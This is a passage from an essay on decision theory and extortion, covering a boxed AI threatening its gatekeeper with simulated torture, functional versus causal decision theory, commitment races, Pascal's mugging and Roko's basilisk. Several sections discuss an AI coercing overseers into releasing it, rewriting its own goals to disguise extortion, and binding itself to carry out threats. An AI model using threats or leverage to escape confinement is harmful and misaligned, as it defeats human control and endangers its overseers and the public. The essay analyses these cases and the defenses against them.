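If Dave counts everyone's deaths, he should refuse however badly the AI predicts, so he doesn't need this argument. The policy matters to targets who would lose less by giving in. The last row is unfavorable to them because a threatener can increase the harm by adding copies, which may take few resources, and each added copy raises the predictive accuracy at which refusing becomes worthwhile.

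On the other hand, an AI that really has exact copies of Dave ought to be an excellent predictor, because it can show them the message and watch what they do. If its predictions are poor, it probably hasn't copied him. So the policy protects best against an AI that can do what Armstrong's AI claims.

Refusing every threat gives much less protection against a threat to torture strangers, because an AI can make that threat without knowing anything about its target. It might send the same message to a thousand laboratories in the hope that one gatekeeper gives in. Refusing would then not make a gatekeeper any less likely to receive the message. One of the first readers of Yudkowsky's answer described a case in between, in which the AI could threaten to simulate a large number of people very like Yudkowsky who don't press the button. He would know that he wasn't one of them, but he would still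 have something to lose if he cared about them.

### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became known, and that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably, though not infallibly, and you are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. People who refuse may rarely be blackmailed, but he argues that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once you are being blackmailed.

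Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts. He also disputes the claim that refusers do better. Of two people who have received the letter, the one who pays loses $1 and the one who refuses is ruined. Refusers do better only if we also count the letters they never receive. Schwarz agrees that counting those letters makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about.

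Even the engineer's answer would depend on the surroundings, since someone might punish everyone who follows functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, because they count a problem as fair only if the outcome depends on nothing but how the agent behaves in it. They say they have found no fair problem in which a rival theory does better, though they concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist wouldn't call Newcomb's problem fair either, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. He thinks functional decision theory does better on all fair problems only if "fair" is defined to suit the theory.

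MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, tries to make the theory's drawback more vivid. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she simulated you and foresaw that you would take the right-hand box. If she had foreseen that you would take the left-hand box, she would have left that box empty. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what you did.

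Functional theory recommends the left-hand box. If your decision procedure chose "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it, there would be no bomb, and you would save $100. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill holds that when you know exactly what each option will give you, you should take the better one. He thinks any acceptable theory must respect this principle. The case has the same structure as blackmail, with the $100 as the ransom and the bomb as the publication of your secret, although it isn't blackmail because the predictor wants nothing from you.

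The AI researcher Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares the person who sees the bomb to a gambler who made a good bet, with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, and lost through bad luck. Demski thinks we should judge a policy by its average result over all the ways the situation could have turned out, using the probabilities that define the problem. People who take the left-hand box save $100 in nearly every case and very rarely burn.

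MacAskill objects that judging by the starting probabilities would have absurd results in other cases. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and liked hummus better. By your starting probabilities, he says, you should still order avocado. Demski answers that a policy can take account of what you learn. Even by the starting probabilities, "order whichever I turn out to like" does better than "always order avocado". Choosing a policy in advance normally leads to the same act as responding to the latest evidence. The exceptions are cases where someone's prediction of your response helps determine what evidence you see, as the blackmailer's does.

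Demski's reply explains how refusing could be the best policy, but I suspect few people facing the bomb would find it comforting.

 

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call such conclusions odd, and grant that enough oddness might be a sign that the theory will fail a test nobody has thought of yet.

MacAskill's other objections affect how many threats the policy covers. A predictor might not model your reasoning at all, and might know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading of functional theory, he says, your choice then has no more connection to her prediction than smoking has to the lesion, so you should take both boxes. By the same reasoning, a functional theorist would pay a blackmailer who picked him because people in his profession usually pay. Demski accepts that taking both boxes may be right when the prediction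 is so crude. The case for refusing is therefore strongest against a threatener that models its target in detail, as one with real copies would.

### Agreeing on the policy without agreeing on the act

The critics don't object to being a person who refuses. MacAskill suggests using causal decision theory to assess people's dispositions as well as their acts. He says defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, and he thinks something similar holds for blackmail. On this view, refusing to pay once the letter has come is an irrational act that results from a rational disposition.

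People generally agree that if you could bind yourself in advance to refuse a $100 demand from a near-perfect predictor, you should. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), a forum post, proposes that you commit now, once, to doing whatever it would have been good to have bound yourself to do. When a threat comes, you refuse out of loyalty to that commitment and don't have to believe that refusing is rational. The post claims that this leads to the same behavior as functional decision theory without its strange claims about the past.

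A causal theorist gains from binding himself only if the threatener hasn't yet made its prediction. Suppose the AI scanned the bank employee's brain at 11:50 and she resolved at 11:53 never to give in. Causal theory gives her no reason to refuse, because her resolution can't affect a prediction the AI has already made from the scan. Functional theory does, because her later reasoning and the AI's simulation of it must reach the same conclusion. The post says that people hardly need to worry about this because nobody has predicted them accurately enough. A brain scan would make such accurate predictions possible.

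Schwarz would rather change what the target wants. A causal theorist will refuse to pay if he is proud enough to prefer that he and the blackmailer both suffer, and blackmailers who know this will avoid him. In Mechanical Blackmail, he would have to value the blackmailer's downfall at more than $999,000. Pride is less useful against a threat to millions of copies, because the threatener can always add more victims without the target's pride growing to match. The threatener may also suffer nothing when it carries out the threat, so pride would give the target little reason to refuse.

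### When the reader may be the prediction

A reader commenting on Schwarz's essay quoted a defender of functional decision theory, who argued that the person holding the letter might be only a hypothetical version of the target, imagined by the blackmailer. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical.

This is a good answer to an imagined reader, but the blackmailer might make her prediction by simulating the target as he reads the letter. The target then can't be sure that he isn't the simulation. If he is, refusing causes the blackmailer to leave the original alone, which saves the original $1,000. If he is the original, refusing costs him $999,000. A causal theorist who wants the original to do well should refuse if he is more than 99.9% sure that he is the simulation.

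How sure he should be that he is the simulation depends on what he expects to do. If he expects to pay, the simulation and the original will both read the letter, and by Elga's principle he is equally likely to be either, so he should pay. If he expects to refuse, and the blackmailer is accurate enough, the original will almost never see the letter, so he is almost certainly the simulation and should refuse. Under causal decision theory, then, he should do whatever he already expects to do.

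A target who cares only about himself has no such reason to refuse. One commenter on MacAskill's bomb noted that a purely selfish simulation gains nothing from taking the left-hand box, because the simulation will end whatever it chooses. A selfish person who doesn't know whether he is real or simulated will therefore consider only the case in which he is real, and will avoid the bomb. Dai now acknowledges this gap in updateless theory.

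### Who commits first

So far the blackmailer has acted on her prediction. She could instead commit, before predicting anything, to running the program against everyone. The table shows the outcomes in Mechanical Blackmail, depending on which side has committed.

| | The blackmailer acts on her prediction | The blackmailer has bound herself to run the program anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The target is willing to pay | He loses $1,000 and she gains it | He loses $1,000 and she gains it |
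| The target has bound himself to refuse | Nobody loses anything | Both lose $1,000,000 |

The target does better to pay if he sees that the blackmailer has bound herself, and she does better to leave him alone if she sees that he has bound himself. Each side therefore wants to commit first and let the other know. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that anyone who might ever want to blackmail someone should announce today that no promise to refuse will make any difference to them. By the same reasoning, a potential target should have made his own announcement even earlier. If both sides bind themselves before either has heard from the other, they end up in the bottom right corner of the table.

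*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) discusses this danger for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. It argues that such agents want to commit as soon as possible and that committing too soon can be disastrous. An agent that commits before learning about its opponents can't take account of what they are like. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* mentions an attempt by Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) to keep agents from being stuck with their past selves' uninformed commitments, but expresses doubt that it works.

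Another proposed remedy is a compulsory delay. Agents would announce commitments that don't bind them yet. After the delay, each would look at the others' announcements and decide whether to confirm its own commitment. This could start new races, and it would help only if everyone accepted the procedure, which an AI willing to torture people might not do.

Simulated victims give a blackmailer a bigger advantage in the race. The blackmailer in the table risks a million dollars by binding herself, which might deter her. An AI that binds itself to torture simulated strangers risks only some computing time, so it can come out ahead even if many targets refuse for each one who gives in. It still gains nothing from a target who refuses, but the victims suffer anyway.

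### Why check whether the threatener is bound?

A commitment affects only someone who believes in it. Suppose the boxed AI offers Dave a proof, based on its own code, that it will carry out its threat. One reader asked why Dave should look. He may be unable to follow the proof or notice a flaw the AI has hidden in it. Even if he could follow it, he would be better off if the AI had no way to convince him, so he seems to have a good reason not to try.

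Another reader answered that the AI might also have bound itself to torture the copies if Dave refused to look. But Dave hasn't inspected the code that would prove this second commitment. The first reader asked what reasoning could have led him to believe in it, and the exchange leaves that question open. The same question applies to an AI that receives a threat from another AI.

Refusing to read the proof is an easy defense, but it doesn't remove the danger. If the AI really has bound itself, it will torture the copies whether or not Dave looks. Refusing does reduce the AI's incentive to bind itself, because the AI can't frighten people with a commitment they never inspect.

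### An AI that offers to stop

Yudkowsky's rule is to ignore blackmail and accept trades that benefit both sides. In 2010 he conceded that nobody had yet formally proved this was the right policy. The rule can also be hard to apply. In a case from the discussion of Armstrong's post, an AI creates a billion people, starts torturing them, and then offers to stop permanently in exchange for something it wants. If it tortures them because it enjoys doing so, its offer is a trade and the target should consider accepting. If it started torturing them to gain bargaining power, the target should refuse.

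Like the nightly tormentor, the AI that enjoys torture isn't making a threat in Schelling's sense. But the extortionist acts the same way and makes the same proposal, and it has good reason to pretend that it enjoys torture. Kokotajlo's agents can't distinguish the two, because he defines them as indifferent to whether their present options result from someone's past malicious behavior.

If an AI extortionist knew that its target gave in only to those who torture for pleasure, it could alter its own goals until it enjoyed torture, and then make its offer honestly. To refuse it, the target would have to work out why the AI has those goals, which is much harder to do from a text terminal. The AI might also have changed itself for several reasons at once.

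A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose that stopping the torture costs the target the equivalent of $1,000 and letting it continue costs him the equivalent of $1,000,000. If he always pays, he pays both the AIs that enjoy torture and the extortionists his policy attracts. If he always refuses, the extortionists stay away, but the AIs that enjoy torture carry on. Refusing is better only if fewer than about one in a thousand of the AIs that would approach a payer enjoy torture for its own sake. That fraction must also include threateners who have bound themselves to ignore refusals and those who mistakenly expect him to pay.

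An AI might also start torturing people because it wrongly thinks its target gives in to blackmail, and the target might mistake an honest trade for blackmail. One reader suggested that a target could avoid getting stuck in such misunderstandings by breaking the policy rarely and at random. But a threatener that knew about these exceptions could keep making threats until one succeeded, unless the exceptions were too rare to make this worthwhile.

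### Can a frightened person keep to a policy?

A threatener that predicts people well will predict what they do when they are terrified. A gatekeeper who sincerely resolves on Monday to refuse every threat gains nothing if he would give in on Tuesday, because the AI predicts that he will give in.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* argues that people can bind themselves to some extent by thinking. Someone who decides in the evening to get up early often does so, even if he doesn't feel like it in the morning. The post treats it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment with his life at stake. A commenter on MacAskill's critique was more doubtful, and thought we probably couldn't make the commitment truly binding without some future technology for modifying ourselves.

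Philosophers have also asked whether it could be rational to keep such a resolution. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan that conflicts with her present preferences. On some of these arguments, it can be rational not to reconsider a decision. On others, it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act one would rather not perform. If either kind of argument succeeds, a target who refuses as planned need not regard his refusal as irrational, but he still has to carry it out under threat of a thousand years of torture.

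Institutions can make it easier to refuse threats by taking the decision away from the frightened person. A bank can require a second signature on large transfers, so that an employee can't pay alone. A laboratory can require more than one gatekeeper's approval to release the AI. It should also tell the AI about this requirement, because a rule the AI doesn't know about won't discourage it from making the threat.

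## Pascal's mugging: a threat against an enormous number of simulated strangers

In the cases so far, the threatener could simulate only a limited number of people. Yudkowsky removed that limit in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A man in the street threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless a passer-by gives him five dollars. He is claiming that our world is a simulation and that he can use the far larger computer it runs on.

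The man threatens strangers rather than copies of the passer-by, and nothing makes her wonder whether she is one of the victims. If she cared only about herself, she could ignore him. The threat works on her only if she thinks that killing strangers is bad, that killing twice as many is twice as bad, and that there is some chance, however small, that he is telling the truth.

### How large the number is

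The notation comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One caret means ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two carets mean repeated exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, about 7.6 trillion. Three carets repeat the two-caret operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers tall. A tower of only four threes equals a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

The man's number, 3^^^^3, comes from a series in which each number is the height of the next tower of 3s. The series starts with 3, about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3, and the man's number is term number 3^^^3.

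### Why a tiny probability doesn't help

Suppose the passer-by would spend $5,000 to save a life, so five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life to her. If the man threatened a million people, she should pay only if she thought the chance that he meant it and could do it was more than one in a billion. She could reasonably think it was lower. But Yudkowsky points out that when the threat is against 3^^^^3 people, even a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters makes almost no difference to the expected number of victims. By this calculation, she should pay even if the man demanded her house.

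She might reply that her probability should shrink as the number grows, but a standard way of assigning probabilities doesn't let it shrink fast enough. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that generates it. The man's story starts out very improbable because its program has to specify a larger world, its laws and his state of mind. But a very short program can compute 3^^^^3, and the method counts only a program's length, not its running time or memory use. Raising the threat from a million victims to 3^^^^3 therefore barely lowers its probability.

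The table shows how many bits of improbability his claim would need to bring the expected number of deaths down to one.

| Claimed victims | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| A million | 20 |
| A quintillion (10^18) | 60 |
| A googol (10^100) | 332 |
| A googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) | 3.3 × 10^100 |
| 3^^^^3 | About 1.6 times a tower of threes one layer shorter |

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a 2013 follow-up, Yudkowsky grants that a full description of the man and his world might well take more than 332 bits, so a threat against a googol people might fail. But nobody can claim that the story takes 10^100 bits to write down, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

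Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money. He worried that an AI built to follow this reasoning literally might sacrifice the Earth for a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 people. A person would dismiss the threat, but he couldn't yet say what rule the person was following that the AI lacked.

### Sums that never settle

The problem arises even without a mugger, because anyone who reasons this way already gives some probability to every describable disaster. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that such an agent's expected utilities add up to a definite number only if its utility function is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good or bad it considers any outcome. The proof covers utility functions that a computer could calculate.

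De Blanc's proof uses hypotheses whose stakes grow faster than their probabilities shrink. If all computer programs are listed in order, let B(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints before stopping. For any function that a computer can calculate, B is larger for infinitely many values of *n*. The agent's probability for the *n*th hypothesis is never lower than some computable minimum, so B(*n*) exceeds one over that minimum infinitely often. De Blanc builds hypotheses whose stakes are at least B(*n*). For infinitely many of them, probability times stakes is therefore at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't settle on a finite value.

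*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility is unbounded in both directions, every policy has an undefined expected utility, so the agent has no grounds for paying or refusing the mugger. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about its own perceptions, which de Blanc compares to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. The passer-by cares about strangers she will never perceive, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to her, though de Blanc thought it might generalize.

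### A mugger who makes an offer

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retold the story as a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Bostrom's mugger has forgotten his gun, so he promises a reward instead. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has magic powers and will keep his word. The man offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, a net gain of 99, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

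The change matters because a policy of refusing threats doesn't require Pascal to refuse a gift. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post from 2010, claims that such a policy solves Yudkowsky's version but not Bostrom's. It is doubtful that it solves even Yudkowsky's, because a man who stops everyone in the street, like an AI that sends one message to a thousand laboratories, isn't deterred by the people who refuse.

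Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009) argues that Pascal's credence should fall as the promised reward rises. Pascal reasons this way earlier in the dialogue, when he gives the mugger one chance in a thousand of returning 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning 20,000. This helps only if the credence falls at least as fast as the reward rises, which still needs to be justified.

Yudkowsky objects that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the problem. He would readily assign a probability below 1 in 10^18 to a random person having the powers the mugger claims. He thinks the problem starts at around a googolplex, where the stakes can outweigh any reduction in probability for the claim's complexity.

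### Do opposite threats cancel out?

One of the first commenters on the 2007 post asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely. The man might kill everyone if she pays and spare them if she doesn't. Pascal's original wager faces a similar objection, since for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it.

Another commenter answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict, and the man has said what he will do. Someone who can run universes may not behave like ordinary people, and a liar has an obvious motive to name a huge number. These doubts make his statement weak evidence, but Yudkowsky argues that the two possibilities cancel only if it is exactly neutral, to within about one part in 3^^^^3. If paying is even slightly more likely to save the people than to kill them, that difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 outweighs any price.

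The reply therefore needs a principle that makes the balance exact, and we have no good reason to expect rough guesses to balance exactly. The reply works better when the number is large but not absurd. If the man threatened a million people, a nearly even balance would leave a difference in expected harm too small to be worth five dollars.

### Hanson's penalty for great influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability should fall as the number rises, because in any world with 3^^^^3 people, very few of them can control what happens to all the others. So whatever probability she gives to such a world, the probability that she is one of the few in control should be tiny. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a "leverage penalty".

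He works it out roughly as follows. Suppose that at most ten people can share sole responsibility for any outcome, and that at most ten decisions can settle any one person's fate. Then a person picked at random from everyone who exists has a probability of at most 100/*N* of settling the fate of *N* people. Multiplying by *N* deaths gives at most 100 expected deaths, before counting any doubt about the man's story, so naming a larger number no longer makes the threat stronger.

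A mugger could try to avoid the penalty by threatening pigs, since a pig can never pay five dollars. Yudkowsky responds by counting, instead of people, positions in the web of causes and effects. Very few positions can uniquely influence 3^^^^3 others, whatever occupies them.

Hanson's penalty resembles the self-sampling assumption with all the victims in the reference class. The extra credence that self-indication gives to populous worlds would cancel the penalty. Anyone who relies on Hanson's reply therefore has to take a side in the same dispute that left Dave, the boxed AI's gatekeeper, unsure whether to give in.

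Yudkowsky later saw a worse problem: some probabilities are too low for any evidence a person could gather to overcome. Suppose the man offers to save a googolplex people, and the passer-by gives this a probability of one in a googolplex. He then opens a hole in the sky through which everyone on the street can see him at a keyboard. She would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence to change her mind, but her eyes take in only around a million bits a second, or about 3 × 10^15 in a century. The chance that her brain has malfunctioned and she is imagining the scene will also always be greater than one in a googolplex. Even if she came to believe that he runs the universe, she could never believe that her five dollars would save a googolplex people. By the same rule, a physicist would have to reject a simple and well-confirmed theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could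 number a googolplex.

She can still act sensibly. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely to appear if the man is honest than if he is lying. Her probability that he is honest then rises from one in a googolplex to a billion in a googolplex. The expected number of lives saved is now a billion, so she pays. Her decision depends on how good his evidence is, regardless of how many lives he claims he can save. Yudkowsky found this better than ignoring the hole in the sky, but was uneasy about someone who pays while insisting that the money will almost certainly do nothing.

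Yudkowsky thinks that a sensible person who saw the sky open would conclude that her original probability had been a mistake. But if the man asked her to imagine the sky opening and raise her probability now, she should refuse. Yudkowsky admits that this is incoherent by the standards of probability theory, but defends it as reasonable for a mind that can't work out all the consequences of its own beliefs. He combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for complexity, because otherwise each of the infinitely many possible numbers of victims would contribute about the same expected harm, and the total would again be infinite. He calls the proposal weak and the problem "wide-open".

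### Putting a limit on how bad things can be

De Blanc considered a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest way out. Suppose that, for the passer-by, no number of deaths can be more than a trillion times as bad as one death. If she values five dollars at a thousandth of a life, she should refuse to pay whenever she gives the man less than one chance in a quadrillion of carrying out his threat. If she gave him one chance in a million, that limit wouldn't protect her, and she could refuse only if her limit were below a thousand times.

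A drawback of the limit is that large disasters stop mattering in proportion to their size. Suppose *n* deaths count as *n* / (1 + *n*/trillion), a smooth formula that never reaches a trillion. The first trillion deaths then count as 500 billion, and the second trillion adds only about 167 billion.

The limit also makes her choices depend on people she can't affect. If 10^24 people had already died in distant galaxies, the formula would give one more death on Earth a weight of about 10^-24, and she would have almost no reason to save a drowning child. She could avoid this by counting only the harm her own choices might cause, but then two people facing the same catastrophe could rank its outcomes differently because they had different options.

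A limit on utility doesn't guarantee that there is a best choice either. Suppose that pressing a button is worth slightly more each day you wait, approaching a limit, and that never pressing it is worth nothing. Waiting one more day is always better, but waiting forever is worst, so no policy is best. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this kind of case for AIXI, an idealized agent that combines Solomonoff induction with expected utility maximization. To ensure that an optimal policy exists, the paper requires a continuous utility function, which rules out a sudden drop in utility between waiting a very long time and waiting forever.

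### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The passer-by could treat any probability below some threshold as zero. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 LessWrong post, defends this by suggesting that very small probabilities violate an assumption behind expected utility theory, though it concedes that the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

Whether a risk falls below her threshold can depend on how she describes it. A danger with a 1% chance of killing everyone this century has about one chance in 5 billion of doing so in any given minute. If her threshold were one in a billion, she would guard against the danger when planning for a century and ignore it when planning minute by minute. She could instead apply the threshold to all her life's choices together, but then she would need to know in advance which choices she would face.

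A threshold also creates a sudden jump. If she sets it at one in a billion, a threat against 3^^^^3 people should outweigh everything else in her life when its probability is just above that, but she should not pay even a cent to prevent it when the probability is just below.

### The debate about fanaticism

Philosophers now discuss the underlying issue as fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of something good or bad enough can outweigh any certain but modest outcome. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it to cover disasters as well as benefits, so the definition applies to threats.

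A chain of small trades makes fanaticism hard to avoid. One certain death seems less bad than a 99% chance of a million deaths, which seems less bad than a 98% chance of a trillion deaths, and so on. Each step cuts the probability by about 1% of its current value and multiplies the deaths by a million. After roughly 2,060 steps, the probability is one in a billion. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, it would be right to let one person die to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of about 10^12,360 deaths.

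Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive consequences. They consider a chain of trades, each of which slightly increases the risk of getting nothing in exchange for a much larger possible gain. Reckless theories imply that every trade is worth making, even though the chain ends with a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Timid theories imply that at least one trade is not worth making, and so permit someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. On the remaining theories, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. A passer-by who refuses the mugger because of bounded utility or a probability threshold is relying on a timid theory.

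Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that fanaticism is highly plausible compared with the alternatives. Besides turning down attractive trades, someone who rejects fanaticism must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide between them. Her rankings must depend on remote events that she can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Often she must also reject a ranking of two gambles that she already knows she would accept if she learned more.

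A fanatic can still refuse the mugger. Fanaticism is the view that for any probability, however small, some stake would be large enough to justify the sacrifice, but it doesn't determine how probable the mugger's claim is. If Hanson is right that the probability falls in proportion as the number of victims rises, the mugger can't reach such a stake by naming bigger numbers. Wilkinson and his opponents disagree about what to value, while the leverage penalty concerns what to believe, so someone could accept both fanaticism and the penalty.

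*Against Anti-Fanaticism* recommends a middle position to people who find fanaticism counterintuitive, which is to have incomplete preferences. They would prefer neither the long shot nor the sure thing, and wouldn't regard the two as equally good. The passer-by would then be permitted to keep her money, but she couldn't say that paying would be a mistake.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that the mugger doesn't need magic powers. In its version, a mugger in a pub asks for a pint by appealing to the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect the long-term future of humanity. Because these stakes and probabilities are realistic, distrusting the mugger isn't enough to dismiss the request.

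### Why the boxed AI is not a Pascal's mugger

Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for cases where the stakes grow faster than a reasonable probability can shrink, and he sees no such problem with numbers up to about 10^80. He complains that people use the term for any argument with high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. The boxed AI's threat to Dave may therefore not be a Pascal's mugging in his sense.

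The AI's hardware limits how many people it can torture, and the 3 million tortures it threatened were equivalent to 300 million deaths. Dave may conclude that the AI is very unlikely to carry them out, but only by examining its hardware and motives.

The general replies to Pascal's mugging help him very little:

- **The leverage penalty.** If the victims are strangers, the penalty is about one in 3 million, which takes only 22 bits of evidence to overcome. An ordinary look around the laboratory could supply that, provided the strangers aren't looking at an identical laboratory. If the victims are exact copies of Dave, no evidence can overcome it, because they see whatever he sees. But then the penalty tells him only that if the AI is honest, he is probably one of the copies.
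- **Bounded utility.** A limit low enough to make 300 million deaths unimportant would reduce the importance of 8 billion deaths even more, and the danger to those 8 billion is his main reason for keeping the AI confined.
- **Ignoring tiny probabilities.** If Dave gives the AI one chance in a thousand of being honest, his threshold would have to be higher than that, and people fasten their seat belts against smaller risks.

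The idea of opposite threats helps Dave more, because here the opposite danger is real. An AI willing to torture 3 million people inside one machine might torture many more once it had access to the world's computers. Dave can estimate both dangers without needing them to balance exactly, and the opposite one may well be larger.

The AI could turn its threat into a true Pascal's mugging by claiming access to a computer outside our universe and threatening 3^^^^3 victims. What Dave knows about the AI's hardware would then be no evidence for or against the claim, and he would have as much reason to believe it as the passer-by has to believe the man in the street.

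## Roko's basilisk: a threat from an AI that does not exist yet

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described a threat that nobody communicates to its targets. It would come from an AI that people might build one day, and the targets are people alive now who work out for themselves what the AI would do to them. The idea became famous as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile whose glance kills, because merely learning of the threat supposedly exposes a person to it.

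Threats of this kind are called acausal blackmail or acausal extortion. Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, who has to send the target a message, an acausal blackmailer relies on the target to predict what it would do, so in principle it could threaten people who died before anyone built it.

### What Roko argued

Roko was writing for people who feared that AI might destroy humanity and gave money to prevent this. Some of them hoped that the first superintelligent AI would follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. An AI with that goal could prevent a great deal of suffering and death, so it would be better if it arrived soon.

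Roko suggested that such an AI might therefore have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than their entire disposable income. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. He expected the AI to single out those who had thought about the argument, because they could best predict what it would do. He admitted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

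Many retellings turn this into an appeal for money, a version of Pascal's wager in which readers must help build the AI or suffer. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later LessWrong post, points out that Roko meant the opposite. A commenter had objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization, rather than donations. Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. He wanted the institute to give up coherent extrapolated volition and choose a goal that would not let an AI punish people who were trying to reduce existential risk.

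The misreading mistakes a conditional for a recommendation. "If we build this AI, it will torture people who didn't help" can be a reason to help build it or a reason not to. According to the same post, the websites that describe the basilisk as a fundraising argument never cite anyone who used it to raise funds.

Roko's answer also counts against his argument. He had thought about the threat more carefully than almost anyone, and it made him want to stop the AI from being created. An AI deciding whether to commit to punishing people would have to take into account everyone who reacted as he did. Whatever theory of rational choice it followed, it might well conclude that the threat made its existence less likely.

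### Where the copies come in

The AI could punish donors directly if they were still alive when it arrived, but it could punish dead donors only by making copies of them. Without a brain scan, it would have to work from letters, photographs, forum posts and other people's memories, and invent whatever these left out. The result would be only a loose copy, and Parfit's and Williams's cases give reason to doubt that a person has selfish reasons to fear even a perfect copy's pain.

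A reader of Roko's post might also worry that she is herself a copy, living in the AI's reconstruction of the early twenty-first century, where her decision whether to donate is the test. Her position would be like Dr. Evil's, except that he knew his duplicate existed, while she can only guess that someone might someday want to make one of her.

### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's own explanation of the argument uses two agents. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that somebody will run later.

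1. Alice has Bob's complete source code and is certain that he will exist.
2. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't.
3. Alice reads the code, so she knows how Bob would respond to either choice.
4. If she dislikes the punishment more than she would miss the money, she leaves it to him.

Bob has never contacted Alice and doesn't exist when she pays, but his threat works because she can predict him perfectly. Even a causal decision theorist would pay in her position, since leaving the money causes Bob to treat her well.

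It is harder to explain why Bob would punish her. Suppose he decides what to do when the time comes, rather than following fixed instructions. If he follows causal decision theory, he won't punish Alice, because her choice is in the past and punishing her gains him nothing. Alice can read this in his code, so she keeps her money.

If Bob follows a policy-based theory, he reasons that Alice had an accurate model of him, so whatever he concludes now is what she predicted. If he concludes that he should punish her for not paying, she will have foreseen it and paid; otherwise, she will have kept the money. He is therefore ready to punish her, but won't have to if she has paid.

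Alice could use the same kind of reasoning against him by adopting a policy of refusing every threat. But nobody has proved that a policy-based agent in Alice's position would refuse, or worked out formally what two such agents would do when facing each other. Dismissing the basilisk only because rational agents ignore blackmail therefore relies on an unfinished theory.

Most of the other objections don't depend on how that contest comes out. They are about the differences between Alice and a real person.

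### Punishing people cannot change what they did

By the time the AI could punish anyone, people would already have donated or kept their money. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle in a 2014 Reddit comment, reprinted in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. Carrying out the threat would use resources and gain the AI nothing.

Human rulers sometimes punish people who failed to support their rise to power, but usually partly to frighten their remaining rivals and subjects. An AI in sole control of the world would not need to frighten anyone.

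This objection is decisive against an AI that follows causal decision theory. It doesn't settle the matter for other AIs, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. Many philosophers deny that two rational agents must always betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and Yudkowsky notes that most of their arguments also weaken this objection.

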